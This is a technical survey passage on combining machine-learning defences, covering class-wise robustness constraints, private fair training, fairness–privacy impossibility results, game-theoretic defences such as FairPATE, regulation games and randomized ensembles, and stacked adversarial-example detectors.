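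An input counts as a robust error if the model gets it wrong without any attack, or if it gets it right but a small perturbation changes the prediction. Xu and colleagues call the second kind a boundary error. They limit clean errors and boundary errors separately, because a heavier weight on robust error as a whole would also put more weight on clean error. For each class $i$, the limits are

$$R_{nat}(i)-R_{nat}\le\tau_1,\qquad R_{bndy}(i)-R_{bndy}\le\tau_2$$

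where $R_{nat}$ and $R_{bndy}$ are the average rates of clean and boundary errors. With ten classes, this makes 20 constraints. Training starts from a model that is already robust. The program repeatedly measures each class's errors on 300 held-out images, adjusts the multipliers and trains the model further.

Raising a multiplier did not reliably fix boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues gave boundary errors on deer up to 4.5 times the usual weight, those errors fell but clean errors on deer rose. They therefore also tried enlarging the perturbations used to train a class that broke its limit, up to 16/255. The table shows test results for limits of five percentage points. The last two columns show how far the worst class's error exceeded the average.

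| Training | Clean accuracy, average / worst class (%) | Robust accuracy, average / worst class (%) | Clean excess | Boundary excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5 / 66.2 | 43.6 / 17.3 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Multipliers | 84.0 / 77.5 | 42.4 / 26.7 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Larger perturbations | 83.1 / 75.1 | 48.1 / 24.5 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| Both | 83.0 / 73.2 | 47.3 / 30.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

Using both methods raised robust accuracy on the worst class by 13 points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5. But no version met both five-point limits on the test images. With only 300 images per class, the measured error rates can easily be off by three points, which may explain some of the excess. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using both methods reduced the clean excess to 5.1 points but left a boundary excess of 15.0. A limit set during training may therefore not hold on new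 data, so the owner has to check the finished model there.

### Fairness limits in private training

A fairness limit creates a privacy problem because training has to use each person's sensitive attribute, such as gender, to measure the gap between groups. The multipliers also depend on those attributes, so the program has to protect the updates to both the model and the multipliers.

Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, do this for neural networks. Their guarantee covers only the sensitive attribute and treats the other features and the labels as public. This is weaker than the usual guarantee of DP-SGD, which covers the whole record, but it means that the gradient of the task loss needs no clipping. The program clips only the gradients of the fairness terms that use the attribute, then adds noise to the update. Once per epoch, it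 also measures each fairness gap on the full dataset, adds noise and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+s\left(|\mu(D_P)-\bar\mu(D_G)|+\text{noise}\right)$$

Here $\mu(D_P)$ is the average for the whole population, such as its approval rate, and $\bar\mu(D_G)$ is the average for one group after clipping. The method aims for exact equality, so the measured gap is never negative, and without noise the multiplier could never fall. Tran and colleagues therefore cap it at $\lambda^{\max}$. The cap also affects privacy, because one person's attribute can change the fairness gradient by at most

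$$\frac{2C_p\lambda^{\max}}{\min_i|B_{G_i}|-1}$$

where $C_p$ is the clipping norm and $|B_{G_i}|$ is the number of people from group $i$ in the batch. The noise has to grow in proportion to this bound. A higher cap allows stronger pressure towards fairness but needs more noise, and so does a smaller group.

The privacy spent on the multipliers adds to the privacy spent on the model. Over $T$ epochs with $n$ records and batches of size $|B|$, the total is

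$$\frac{Tn}{|B|}\,\varepsilon_p+T\varepsilon_d$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ is the cost of one model update and $\varepsilon_d$ the cost of one round of multiplier updates. These costs are in Rényi differential privacy, a variant in which the costs of successive steps simply add up and which converts to the usual $\varepsilon$ at the end. With 10,000 records, batches of 100 and 50 epochs, the budget has to cover 5,000 model updates and 50 multiplier updates. There are far fewer multiplier updates, but each one uses every record, so it gets none of the extra privacy that comes from drawing a random batch.

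Tran and colleagues tested the method at $\varepsilon=1$ on three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a bank's client would open a term deposit (Bank), whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (Income), and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (Compas). They grouped people by age for Bank and by gender for Income and Compas. The table uses equalised odds.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unprotected (%) | Gap, unprotected (points) | Accuracy, private and fair (%) | Gap, private and fair (points) |
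|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 80.0 | 23.9 | 80.8 | 18.8 |
| Income | 84.8 | 9.4 | 84.1 | 4.4 |
| Compas | 68.3 | 11.8 | 67.7 | 11.5 |

On Income, the method halved the gap and lowered accuracy by less than a point. An existing fair method without privacy did about as well, with 84.0% accuracy and a gap of 4.2 points, so adding privacy did little harm there. On Compas, the gap hardly changed, and on Bank the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation of 7.6 points. Requiring equal approval rates on Income had a larger effect, cutting the gap from 18.1 points to 1.9 and accuracy from 84.8% to 79.9%.

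Accuracy fell slightly as the privacy budget became looser, because training with less noise measured the gaps more precisely and enforced fairness more strictly. When one noisy procedure enforces both defences, a small loss of accuracy can therefore mean that the fairness constraint is having little effect.

### Small datasets and the cost of repeated updates

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues compare a method that updates multipliers repeatedly with one that uses the sensitive data only once. Both aim for equalised odds within a tolerance $\gamma$ and keep the sensitive attribute private.

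The one-time method adjusts the trained classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. It counts the people in each combination of group, true label and prediction, and adds noise to the counts. It then solves a small constrained problem to find the probability of approving a person with a given prediction and group. With two groups, 2,000 records and $\varepsilon=1$, the paper's theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the noise adds at most 12 percentage points to the error of the same method without privacy. With 20,000 records, the bound is 1.2 points. The method has to know each person's group whenever it makes a decision, which the law may forbid.

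The repeated method avoids that. In each round, a "Learner" picks a classifier that does well under the current multipliers, and an "Auditor" measures the fairness violations and raises the multipliers on the worst ones. Both steps include randomness for privacy. The final model picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random for each decision, so it is a mixture like that of A and B. The multipliers can add up to at most $B$. With high probability, the mixture's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most $2\nu$, and its fairness gap is at most

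$$\gamma+\frac{1+2\nu}{B}$$

Without privacy, more rounds can make $\nu$ as small as desired, so a large $B$ only adds computing time. When training must also be private, each extra round needs more noise, and $\nu$ grows in proportion to $B$. Raising $B$ from 10 to 20 lowers the $1/B$ part of the excess gap from 0.10 to 0.05 but doubles the bound on excess error. Jagielski and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that appears only when a model must be accurate, fair and private at once.

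They tested both methods on about 2,000 records of American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The one-time method gave good results at meaningful privacy budgets, but the repeated method did not. They calculated that the repeated method would reach the same accuracy and fairness at reasonable budgets with ten times as many records, assuming the new records resembled the old ones. Its guarantee requires a private learner that finds nearly the best classifier in every round, but the experiments used a heuristic instead.

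*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) presents RaCO-DP, which it describes as the first general method for private training with any limits on rates, such as a false-positive rate. Most earlier private methods handled only fairness limits. A rate depends on many people's predictions, so training can't simply clip each person's contribution, as DP-SGD does. RaCO-DP works around this and then alternates private updates of the model and the multipliers. The number of limits is therefore less of an obstacle than the number of kinds of defence. Xu and colleagues used 20 limits, but all concerned differences between classes in one adversarially trained model.

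### When a guarantee of fairness and privacy is impossible

If no model can meet all the limits, the multipliers keep rising until the penalties outweigh the task loss. Training may then produce a model that gives everyone the same answer, which satisfies equalised odds perfectly but makes the model useless.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argue that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates even for a learner that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, reports a gap in their proof and proves a stronger result. If a learner satisfies pure differential privacy, in which the allowance $\delta$ is zero, and must always produce an approximately fair classifier, whatever the population, then it can only produce a constant classifier, which gives everyone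 the same answer.

The proof starts from the privacy guarantee with $\delta=0$. A small change to the data can divide the probability of producing a given classifier by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so it can't turn a positive probability into zero. A series of small changes can turn any population into any other. Any classifier that the learner might produce for one population is therefore one it might produce for every population, so it has to be fair in all of them.

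No classifier that gives different people different answers can be fair on every population. Suppose it rejects some person in group 0 and approves some person in group 1. It is then grossly unfair to group 0 in a population where nearly everyone in group 0 resembles the first person but deserves approval, and nearly everyone in group 1 resembles the second but deserves rejection. If it instead approves the person in group 0 and rejects the one in group 1, a similar population makes it unfair to group 1.

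The argument holds for any finite $\varepsilon$, however large, so loosening the privacy budget doesn't help. A fair and accurate model may still exist for the real population, and the argument doesn't show that such models are rare, but a private learner can't guarantee that it will avoid every unfair one. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, no classifier with exactly equal true-positive rates is more accurate than a constant one, even without a privacy requirement.

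Relaxing either assumption avoids the theorem. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that Jagielski and colleagues don't contradict the impossibility result because they allow a positive $\delta$. That explains their repeated method, but their one-time method has $\delta=0$ and avoids the theorem because it guarantees fairness only with high probability and protects only the sensitive attribute. Cummings and colleagues also show that a learner can protect whole records and still be accurate and approximately fair with high probability. Agarwal leaves open whether the impossibility would hold for a narrower, more realistic range of populations.

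Such a fairness guarantee is weaker when the smallest combination of group and true label makes up less of the data. For the one-time method with two groups, 20,000 records and $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee allows the gap to exceed its tolerance by two percentage points if that combination makes up 10% of the data, and by 23 points if it makes up 1%.

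## Game-theoretic methods

Constrained training resembles a contest in which one update changes the model to lower the objective and another changes the multipliers to raise it. Game theory studies such situations, where the result of one decision depends on what others decide. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs that measure how well each player does under every combination of choices.

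Researchers have used game theory to extend adversarial training with a defence against bad training data, to work out how private and fair a model will be when its builder and regulators want different things, and to pick a defence at random so that an attacker can't prepare for it.

### Equilibria in a two-by-two game

Suppose a defender can use one of two defences and an attacker can use one of two attacks. The defender's payoff is robust accuracy in percent, which the attacker wants to minimise.

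| | Attack A | Attack B | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Defence 2 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. No pair of fixed choices meets that condition here. If the defender uses defence 1, the attacker prefers attack B. The defender then prefers defence 2, the attacker switches to attack A, and the defender goes back to defence 1.

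The game does have an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. If the defender uses defence 1 with probability $p$, robust accuracy is $60p+30(1-p)$ against attack A and $20p+50(1-p)$ against attack B. Both equal 40 when $p=1/3$, so using defence 1 a third of the time guarantees 40% against either attack, while the better single defence guarantees only 30%. The attacker can hold the defender to 40% by using each attack half the time.

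In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. A defender who has to commit openly to one defence should choose defence 2, which guarantees 30%. Announcing the probabilities of the random choice does no harm in this game, as long as the attacker can't tell which defence will handle a given input.

### Dropping outliers during adversarial training

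Adversarial training is a leader-follower game, because the attack responds to the current model. It works badly when some training labels are wrong, since the model then learns to defend wrong answers. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, deal with both problems in one objective, called ORAT:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}(\theta),\qquad \ell_j(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),y_j)$$

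Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$ after the worst perturbation, and $\ell_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest of these losses. Training ignores the $m$ largest losses, which probably come from outliers such as mislabelled examples. It also ignores the smallest ones, which mostly come from easy examples in large groups. With 100 examples, $m=10$ and $k=90$, it uses the losses ranked 11th to 90th.

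Hu and colleagues replace the ranking with two adjustable thresholds to avoid sorting the whole dataset at every step. An example affects the model only if its loss lies between the two. The program lowers the bottom threshold when too few examples fall in this range, and raises the top one when too few fall below it. Without the sorting, each step takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training.

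Hu and colleagues tested ORAT by replacing some training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of up to 2/255, 10% wrong labels reduced the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 48.18% to 20.25%. ORAT reached 22.27%, recovering only about two of the 28 lost points. With 40% wrong labels, ORAT averaged 30.12% clean and 21.48% robust accuracy over ten runs, against 21.82% and 17.02% for adversarial training.

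With 10% wrong labels, deleting suspected outliers before adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 19.59%, slightly lower than leaving them in. This supports combining the two defences in one objective instead of applying them in sequence. But on CIFAR-10, with 20% wrong labels and perturbations of up to 8/255, ORAT scored 23.35% against AutoAttack, barely higher than the 23.06% for ordinary adversarial training.

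ORAT needs good values for $k$ and $m$, which Hu and colleagues found by grid search. The right $m$ depends on the number of outliers, which an owner may not know. Random label errors are also an easier test than deliberate poisoning. Models often learn a backdoor trigger quickly, so poisoned examples may have small losses and stay in the training set. An owner's watermark images have arbitrary labels, so they could have large losses, and ORAT would then drop them.

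### FairPATE and the frontier it maps

With both penalty weights and fixed limits, an engineer decides how much privacy to give up for fairness. In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead propose mapping the Pareto frontier and letting officials or the public choose a point on it.

They found that applying the two defences in sequence can waste privacy. Suppose an engineer evens out two groups by deleting records before private training. Adding one person can change which other records the engineer deletes, so that person affects the model through several records. If $\gamma$ is the largest gap the engineer allows between the groups, the guarantee for the whole pipeline weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $K\varepsilon$, where

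$$K=2+\left\lceil\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With $\gamma=0.05$, private training at $\varepsilon=1$ gives only $\varepsilon=3$ overall. The noise in private training can also change the model's predictions and reopen the gap.

The FairPATE method applies both defences at the same point. It builds on PATE, an alternative to DP-SGD in which an engineer splits the private data into parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for unlabelled public images, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. It skips images on which the teachers disagree too much, because those labels would reveal more about individual teachers. A "student" model learns from the labelled images, and the owner releases only the student.

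FairPATE adds a fairness check to each vote. For group $z$ and predicted class $k$, it measures the gap

$$\Gamma(z,k)=P(\hat Y=k\mid Z=z)-P(\hat Y=k\mid Z\ne z)$$

This measure, called demographic parity, ignores the true labels, unlike equalised odds. FairPATE counts the labels each group has received and withholds any label that would push a gap above $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05 and the teachers have labelled 55 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men as smiling. Labelling the next woman as smiling would raise the rate for women to 56 out of 101, or 55.4%, and the gap to 5.4 points, so FairPATE withholds the label.

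The student runs the same check on its own predictions and sometimes declines to answer. Coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, is therefore another quantity to trade off, along with accuracy, privacy and fairness. On UTKFace face images at $\varepsilon=3$, the model answers 84% of queries with a limit of 0.05. Relaxing the limit to 0.1 raises coverage to 89% and accuracy by 1.5 points.

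The next table shows results for predicting gender on UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute. Yaghini and colleagues also tested FairDP-SGD, which adds a fairness penalty to DP-SGD and computes the penalty on public images to save privacy budget. The last column is accuracy multiplied by coverage.

| Priority | Method | ε | Largest gap | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Correct answers, share of all images (%) |
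|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8 | 78 | 65 |
| Fairness | FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2 | 72 | 58 |
| Privacy | FairPATE | 2.0 | 0.13 | 74.0 | 98 | 73 |
| Privacy | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.15 | 75.3 | 99 | 75 |
| Accuracy | FairPATE | 10.0 | 0.20 | 82.9 | 97 | 80 |
| Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 10.0 | 0.10 | 81.3 | 96 | 78 |

FairPATE's accuracy is highest under the strictest fairness limit, probably because accuracy counts only the images the model answers. Counting refusals as errors lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%. A hospital would need a doctor to read every X-ray the model declined, and whether a patient got an answer could depend on which patients came before.

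FairPATE is more accurate than FairDP-SGD on UTKFace when the privacy budget is loose, but on a coloured version of MNIST at $\varepsilon=1$ it scored 73.8% and FairDP-SGD scored 88.8%. Yaghini and colleagues' claim that FairPATE saves privacy budget by rejecting unfair labels before releasing them is doubtful, because the program computes the noisy vote before it checks fairness, and withholding a label can reveal how the teachers voted. The accounting should include the privacy loss from that vote.

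### A game between a builder and two regulators

A frontier shows which models are possible, but the company that trains a model and a regulator may prefer different points on it. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this conflict as a repeated leader-follower game between a model builder, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator.

The regulators set a maximum fairness gap $\gamma$ and a maximum privacy budget $\varepsilon$. Each regulator's loss is the amount by which the model exceeds its limit:

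$$\ell_{fair}=\max(0,\hat\gamma-\gamma),\qquad \ell_{priv}=\max(0,\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are the regulators' estimates for the builder's model. They fine the builder in proportion to the excess, at rates $C_{fair}$ and $C_{priv}$. The builder's loss is

$$\ell_{build}=\text{error}+\lambda_{fair}C_{fair}\,\ell_{fair}+\lambda_{priv}C_{priv}\,\ell_{priv}$$

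The factors $\lambda$ convert fines into the units of the builder's performance score and reflect how much the builder wants to avoid them. In the experiments with FairPATE, this score gives accuracy a weight of 70% and coverage a weight of 30%. With $\lambda_{priv}=0.01$ and $C_{priv}=1.5$, exceeding the privacy limit by one unit of $\varepsilon$ brings a fine equivalent to losing 1.5 points of the score. If that extra unit would raise the score by two points, the builder gains by exceeding the limit and paying the fine. If fines are too high, the builder may decide not to release a model.

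A regulator can't easily measure the privacy of a finished model from outside. Yaghini and colleagues get round this with an algorithm called ParetoPlay, in which all the players share a frontier computed in advance:

1. Before the game, train models at many combinations of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, and keep the results that no other result dominates.
2. If the regulators lead, they choose a starting point on this frontier.
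3. The players then take turns. Each uses the frontier to estimate how a small change in the settings would affect its own loss, and moves them in the direction that lowers it. The builder can change both settings, while each regulator normally changes only its own.
4. After each move, train a model at the new settings, add its results to the shared set and recompute the frontier.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

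The shared frontier coordinates the players as a traffic light coordinates drivers, none of whom gains by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, which is a broader category than the Nash equilibrium and easier to compute. Yaghini and colleagues prove that ParetoPlay reaches a correlated equilibrium if all players stay on the frontier, and sketch a proof that the process converges.

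Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with FairPATE on three sets of face images, and on MNIST with a method from Esipova and colleagues that reduces the unfairness caused by clipping. Without fines, the builder ended up breaking the fairness or privacy limit in all four games. With fines on UTKFace, the model's accuracy and the share of queries it answered were both 5 points higher on average when the builder led than when the regulators led. But the fairness gap was 0.02 larger, and $\varepsilon$ was higher by 4, which weakens the privacy bound by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should set their requirements first.

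They also looked for fines that stop violations without harming the model more than necessary. On UTKFace, $C_{fair}=3$ and $C_{priv}=1.5$ removed the fairness violations and most of the privacy violations without reducing accuracy. Lower fairness fines allowed up to 8% more coverage but left the model less fair. Very high privacy fines sometimes weakened privacy, raising $\varepsilon$ by 0.25 on average, especially when fairness fines were low.

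Regulators don't know how much a builder minds paying fines, so they may have to adjust the rates as they go. Enforcing one defence can also push a builder to weaken another. In one simulation, the fairness and privacy rates both started at 1, and many games exceeded the fairness limit by about 0.06. Raising both rates to 3 ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger, so the regulators had to raise the privacy rate to 4.5.

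### What regulation games assume

The players in these simulations are programs that follow fixed rules, so the results depend on the losses and step sizes chosen for them. The simulations also kept $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, so the first-mover difference of 4 is nearly half the possible range. This difference may not predict what real companies and agencies would do.

ParetoPlay also depends on players sharing honest information. Yaghini and colleagues argue that misreporting doesn't benefit a player, because the other players train their own models and correct the shared results. A real regulator could do this only with suitable data and a good knowledge of the builder's training method.

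The players can use different datasets, but these must lead to similar frontiers. In the 2023 study, the face-image datasets UTKFace and FairFace had similarly shaped frontiers. When the regulators used FairFace and the builder used UTKFace, the game usually kept violations low on both. It failed in one case, where the fairness regulator had set its limit close to the largest gap that models trained on FairFace could reach at that privacy budget. The regulator therefore never saw a violation or issued a fine, while the builder kept relaxing fairness and broke the limit on UTKFace.

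The theory also has a gap. Yaghini and colleagues argue that players with similar data will find similar frontiers, and they describe finding a frontier as minimising weighted sums of the losses. But this method can miss part of a frontier, as it misses model C in the earlier three-model example.

### Choosing a defence at random

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, extend the two-by-two game to many defences and attacks. Their method, GaME, fills a table with the robust accuracy $R_{d,a}$ of each defence $d$ against each attack $a$. It then finds the probabilities $p_d$ that give the highest guaranteed score $r$:

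$$\max_{p,\,r}\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_d p_dR_{d,a}\ge r\;\text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_d p_d=1,\quad p_d\ge0$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For the two-by-two case, the solution is $p_1=1/3$ and $r=40$. Rathbun and colleagues also include an "attack" that leaves the input unchanged, so that clean accuracy counts towards the guarantee.

Choosing a defence at random helps only if the defences have different weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, Rathbun and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time on average. Their seven defences included adversarially trained models, models that transform each image at random, and spiking neural networks, which process signals as pulses. They attacked each defence alone and each pair together, for a total of 28 attacks.

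The best single defence, an adversarially trained network, kept a robust accuracy of at least 45% against every attack. GaME used it for 36.5% of inputs and used a spiking network for another 27%, although some attacks defeated the spiking network completely. The spiking network can't protect a system alone, but many attacks on the other defences don't fool it, so an attacker has to divide their effort between them.

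| Method | CIFAR-10, robust / clean (%) | Tiny ImageNet, robust / clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust single defence | 45 / 81.89 | 11 / – |
| One defence, equal probabilities | 51.64 / 89.00 | 18.25 / 56.50 |
| One defence, GaME probabilities | 56.37 / 85.96 | 22.36 / 72.00 |
| Random group, averaged predictions | 62.94 / 93.70 | 24.20 / 73.00 |
| Random group that can reject inputs | 82.31 / 82.60 | 57.39 / 63.70 |

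The "random group" rows use groups of up to four defences for CIFAR-10 and three for Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The last row uses groups of up to two.

Choosing one defence at random raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 points. Nearly seven of those points came from the random choice itself. Solving for the best probabilities added fewer than five and lowered clean accuracy by three points. Rathbun and colleagues report a larger gain of 37.3 points, but it requires groups of defences that can reject an input as adversarial, and they count a rejected adversarial example as a success. Without rejection, their best robust accuracy was 63%. A different version had the best clean accuracy, 96.2%, with 61.24% robust accuracy.

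### Attacks designed against the mixture

The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. Suppose the attacker in the two-by-two game finds an attack C that leaves each defence with 35%. Every mixture then scores 35% against it, so the guarantee falls from 40% to 35%.

Experiments by Rathbun and colleagues show how much a new attack can lower robust accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a pair of models that could reject inputs had a robust accuracy of 85.3% against the team's first multi-model attack, and zero after the team adapted the attack to the way the pair voted. They included the adapted attack when they tested the mixtures with rejection. But their attacks target at most two defences at once, because the method works poorly against three or more, while the GaME mixture for CIFAR-10 uses five. An attack designed against all five might lower the mixture's robust accuracy of 56.37%.

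The averages in the table also don't account for the attacker's freedom to choose a different attack for each image. Suppose that, on one image, attack A fools only defence 2 and attack B fools only defence 1. If the defender chooses defence 2 with probability 2/3, attack A is the better choice for that image and succeeds with probability 2/3. On other images, attack B may work better, so an attacker who picks the best attack for each image can do more damage than any fixed attack or random mixture of attacks. Rathbun and colleagues report the lowest score against any one attack, which doesn't allow for this.

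Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse an attacker who adapts to each input and knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the random choice. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each of two classifiers. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Using each classifier half the time gives an error rate of

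$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$$

This is lower than the error of the better classifier only if $q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise, no mixture does better than that classifier alone. When the condition holds, equal probabilities are best, because with any other split the attacker can cause more errors by targeting the more probable classifier on the inputs counted in $q$. The one-third mixture, which is best against two fixed attacks, is therefore never the single best choice against this stronger attacker.

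For example, if the attacker can fool each classifier on half the inputs and $q$ is 0.1, mixing them lowers the error rate from 50% to 45%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that a mixture's error rate can't be lower than the better classifier's error rate or half the worse classifier's error rate, whichever is smaller. For the CIFAR-10 defence with 45% robust accuracy and the spiking network that scored zero, these limits are 55% and 50%, so mixing the two could give at most 50% robust accuracy. Any gain over the better classifier alone would require $q$ to exceed 0.45, which is hard to reach because perturbations that fool one model often fool another.

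*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) tested a published mixture with an attack designed for random mixtures. The mixture's robust accuracy fell below that of a single adversarially trained model, although it had seemed about 15 points better under a standard attack.

### The cost of filling the table, and other risks

Rathbun and colleagues took 2.9 hours to run the seven CIFAR-10 defences on 22,400 adversarial images and solve the game, using a desktop computer with one graphics card. That excludes the time to train the defences and create the attacks. They left out one stronger defence because attacking it would have taken too much computing. If there is an attack on every defence and every pair of defences, the game's table has 196 entries for seven defences and 4,200 for 20. Adding a defence or attack also means solving the game again.

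The table's entries are also estimates, which Rathbun and colleagues computed from 800 images per attack and tested on another 200. With 200 images, a measured accuracy near 56% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Tests on smaller samples suggest that 150 images per attack may be enough to build the table for CIFAR-10, but Rathbun and colleagues don't know whether that holds for datasets with more classes.

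GaME handles only evasion, and choosing models at random could weaken protection against other risks. If only one of two equally likely models has a watermark, the watermark will appear in about half the answers. Training several models on the same private records also uses more of the privacy budget. Adding privacy or fairness to the payoff table would require a common unit, which different defences don't have.

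## Several defences against the same evasion attack

An owner can run several evasion defences on every input instead of choosing one at random. Researchers have combined them to catch attacks that a single defence misses, to resist several kinds of perturbation, and to recover the clean accuracy that a robust model loses.

### Why a stack of weak defences can stay weak

An attacker who knows about all three detectors in a stack can search for an input that gets past every one. Against such an attacker, the stack helps only if these inputs are rare or need a much larger change to the image. If each detector misses 10% of adversarial examples and their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.1%, but that figure doesn't apply when the attacker searches for inputs that all three miss.

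*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three stacks in this way. They distinguish a static attacker, who ignores the defences, from an adaptive attacker, who knows all of them and designs the attack accordingly. Their adaptive attacks defeated all three stacks, so they compared how far each image had to change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

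Feature squeezing combines two defences, reducing an image's colours and smoothing it. It compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers expected the two defences to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The table gives the average distance an attack had to move an image to succeed.

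| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, used as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attack had to change images only 23% more to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone, and on CIFAR-10 it changed them less. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes, because an image that gets past the combined detector will usually also fool the classifier after colour reduction. Each measured change is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

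The second stack, a general classifier with a set of specialists, raised the distance on MNIST from 1.38 to 2.50. The third combined three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small a change for a person to notice. The detectors also shared weaknesses. For two of the detectors, examples built to fool either one also fooled the third more than 90% of the time. The rates for the other pairings ranged from 18% to 51%.

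If an attack targets only one defence in a stack, a low success rate doesn't prove that the stack is strong, because an attack on all the defences might succeed more often. Rathbun and colleagues tested Trash is Treasure, a defence that perturbs each input by attacking one model and then classifies the result with a second. One version kept a robust accuracy of at least 52% on CIFAR-10 under two standard attacks, but its accuracy fell below 9% under an attack that accounted for the defence's random steps.

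*ATHENA* (2020) presents a more favourable view of weak defences. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote. Each transformation works against some attacks and not others, so a large and varied set should cover more attacks than two or three defences. This is a good reason to expect better protection against existing attacks, but a weaker reason to expect protection against attacks designed to fool the combined vote.

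A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of every component and of the rule that combines them. It must also account for components that hide gradients. Colour reduction, for example, often gives the same output after a tiny change to a pixel, so a gradient-based attack has no useful gradient to follow even where adversarial examples exist. Testers can check for this by adding an attack that needs no gradients. If it succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed, the robust accuracy measured with those attacks was too high.

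### Three ways to limit a perturbation

Most adversarial training uses one definition of a small change, and a model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. The three usual measures of a perturbation $\delta$ are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L1 norm adds up all the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each one by 0.03 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of 1.66 and an L1 norm of 92. Changing 12 values by 1, the full range, gives norms of 1, 3.46 and 12. Limits of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 would allow the first change only under L-infinity and the second only under L1.

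Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that resisting one type of perturbation can rule out resisting another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature reveals little about the label, but with 10,000 of them and $\eta=0.02$, the sign of their sum matches the label 98% of the time.

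An L-infinity attacker with a limit of $2\eta=0.04$ can shift every weak feature so that together they look typical of the other class, but can barely move the strong one. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature, but would need a limit of 400 to shift all the weak ones.

Now suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The input could come from class +1 after the L-infinity attack or from class −1 after the L1 attack, and nothing in it shows which. Any answer is wrong in one of the two cases, so the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

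The conflict is milder on real images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations to 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in L1. They measured union accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every type of attack. A model trained only against L-infinity attacks had 71.0% robust accuracy against them but 16.4% union accuracy. Their best model trained on both types reached 61.1% union accuracy. Without a trade-off, a single model could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of the L1-trained model against L1 attacks.

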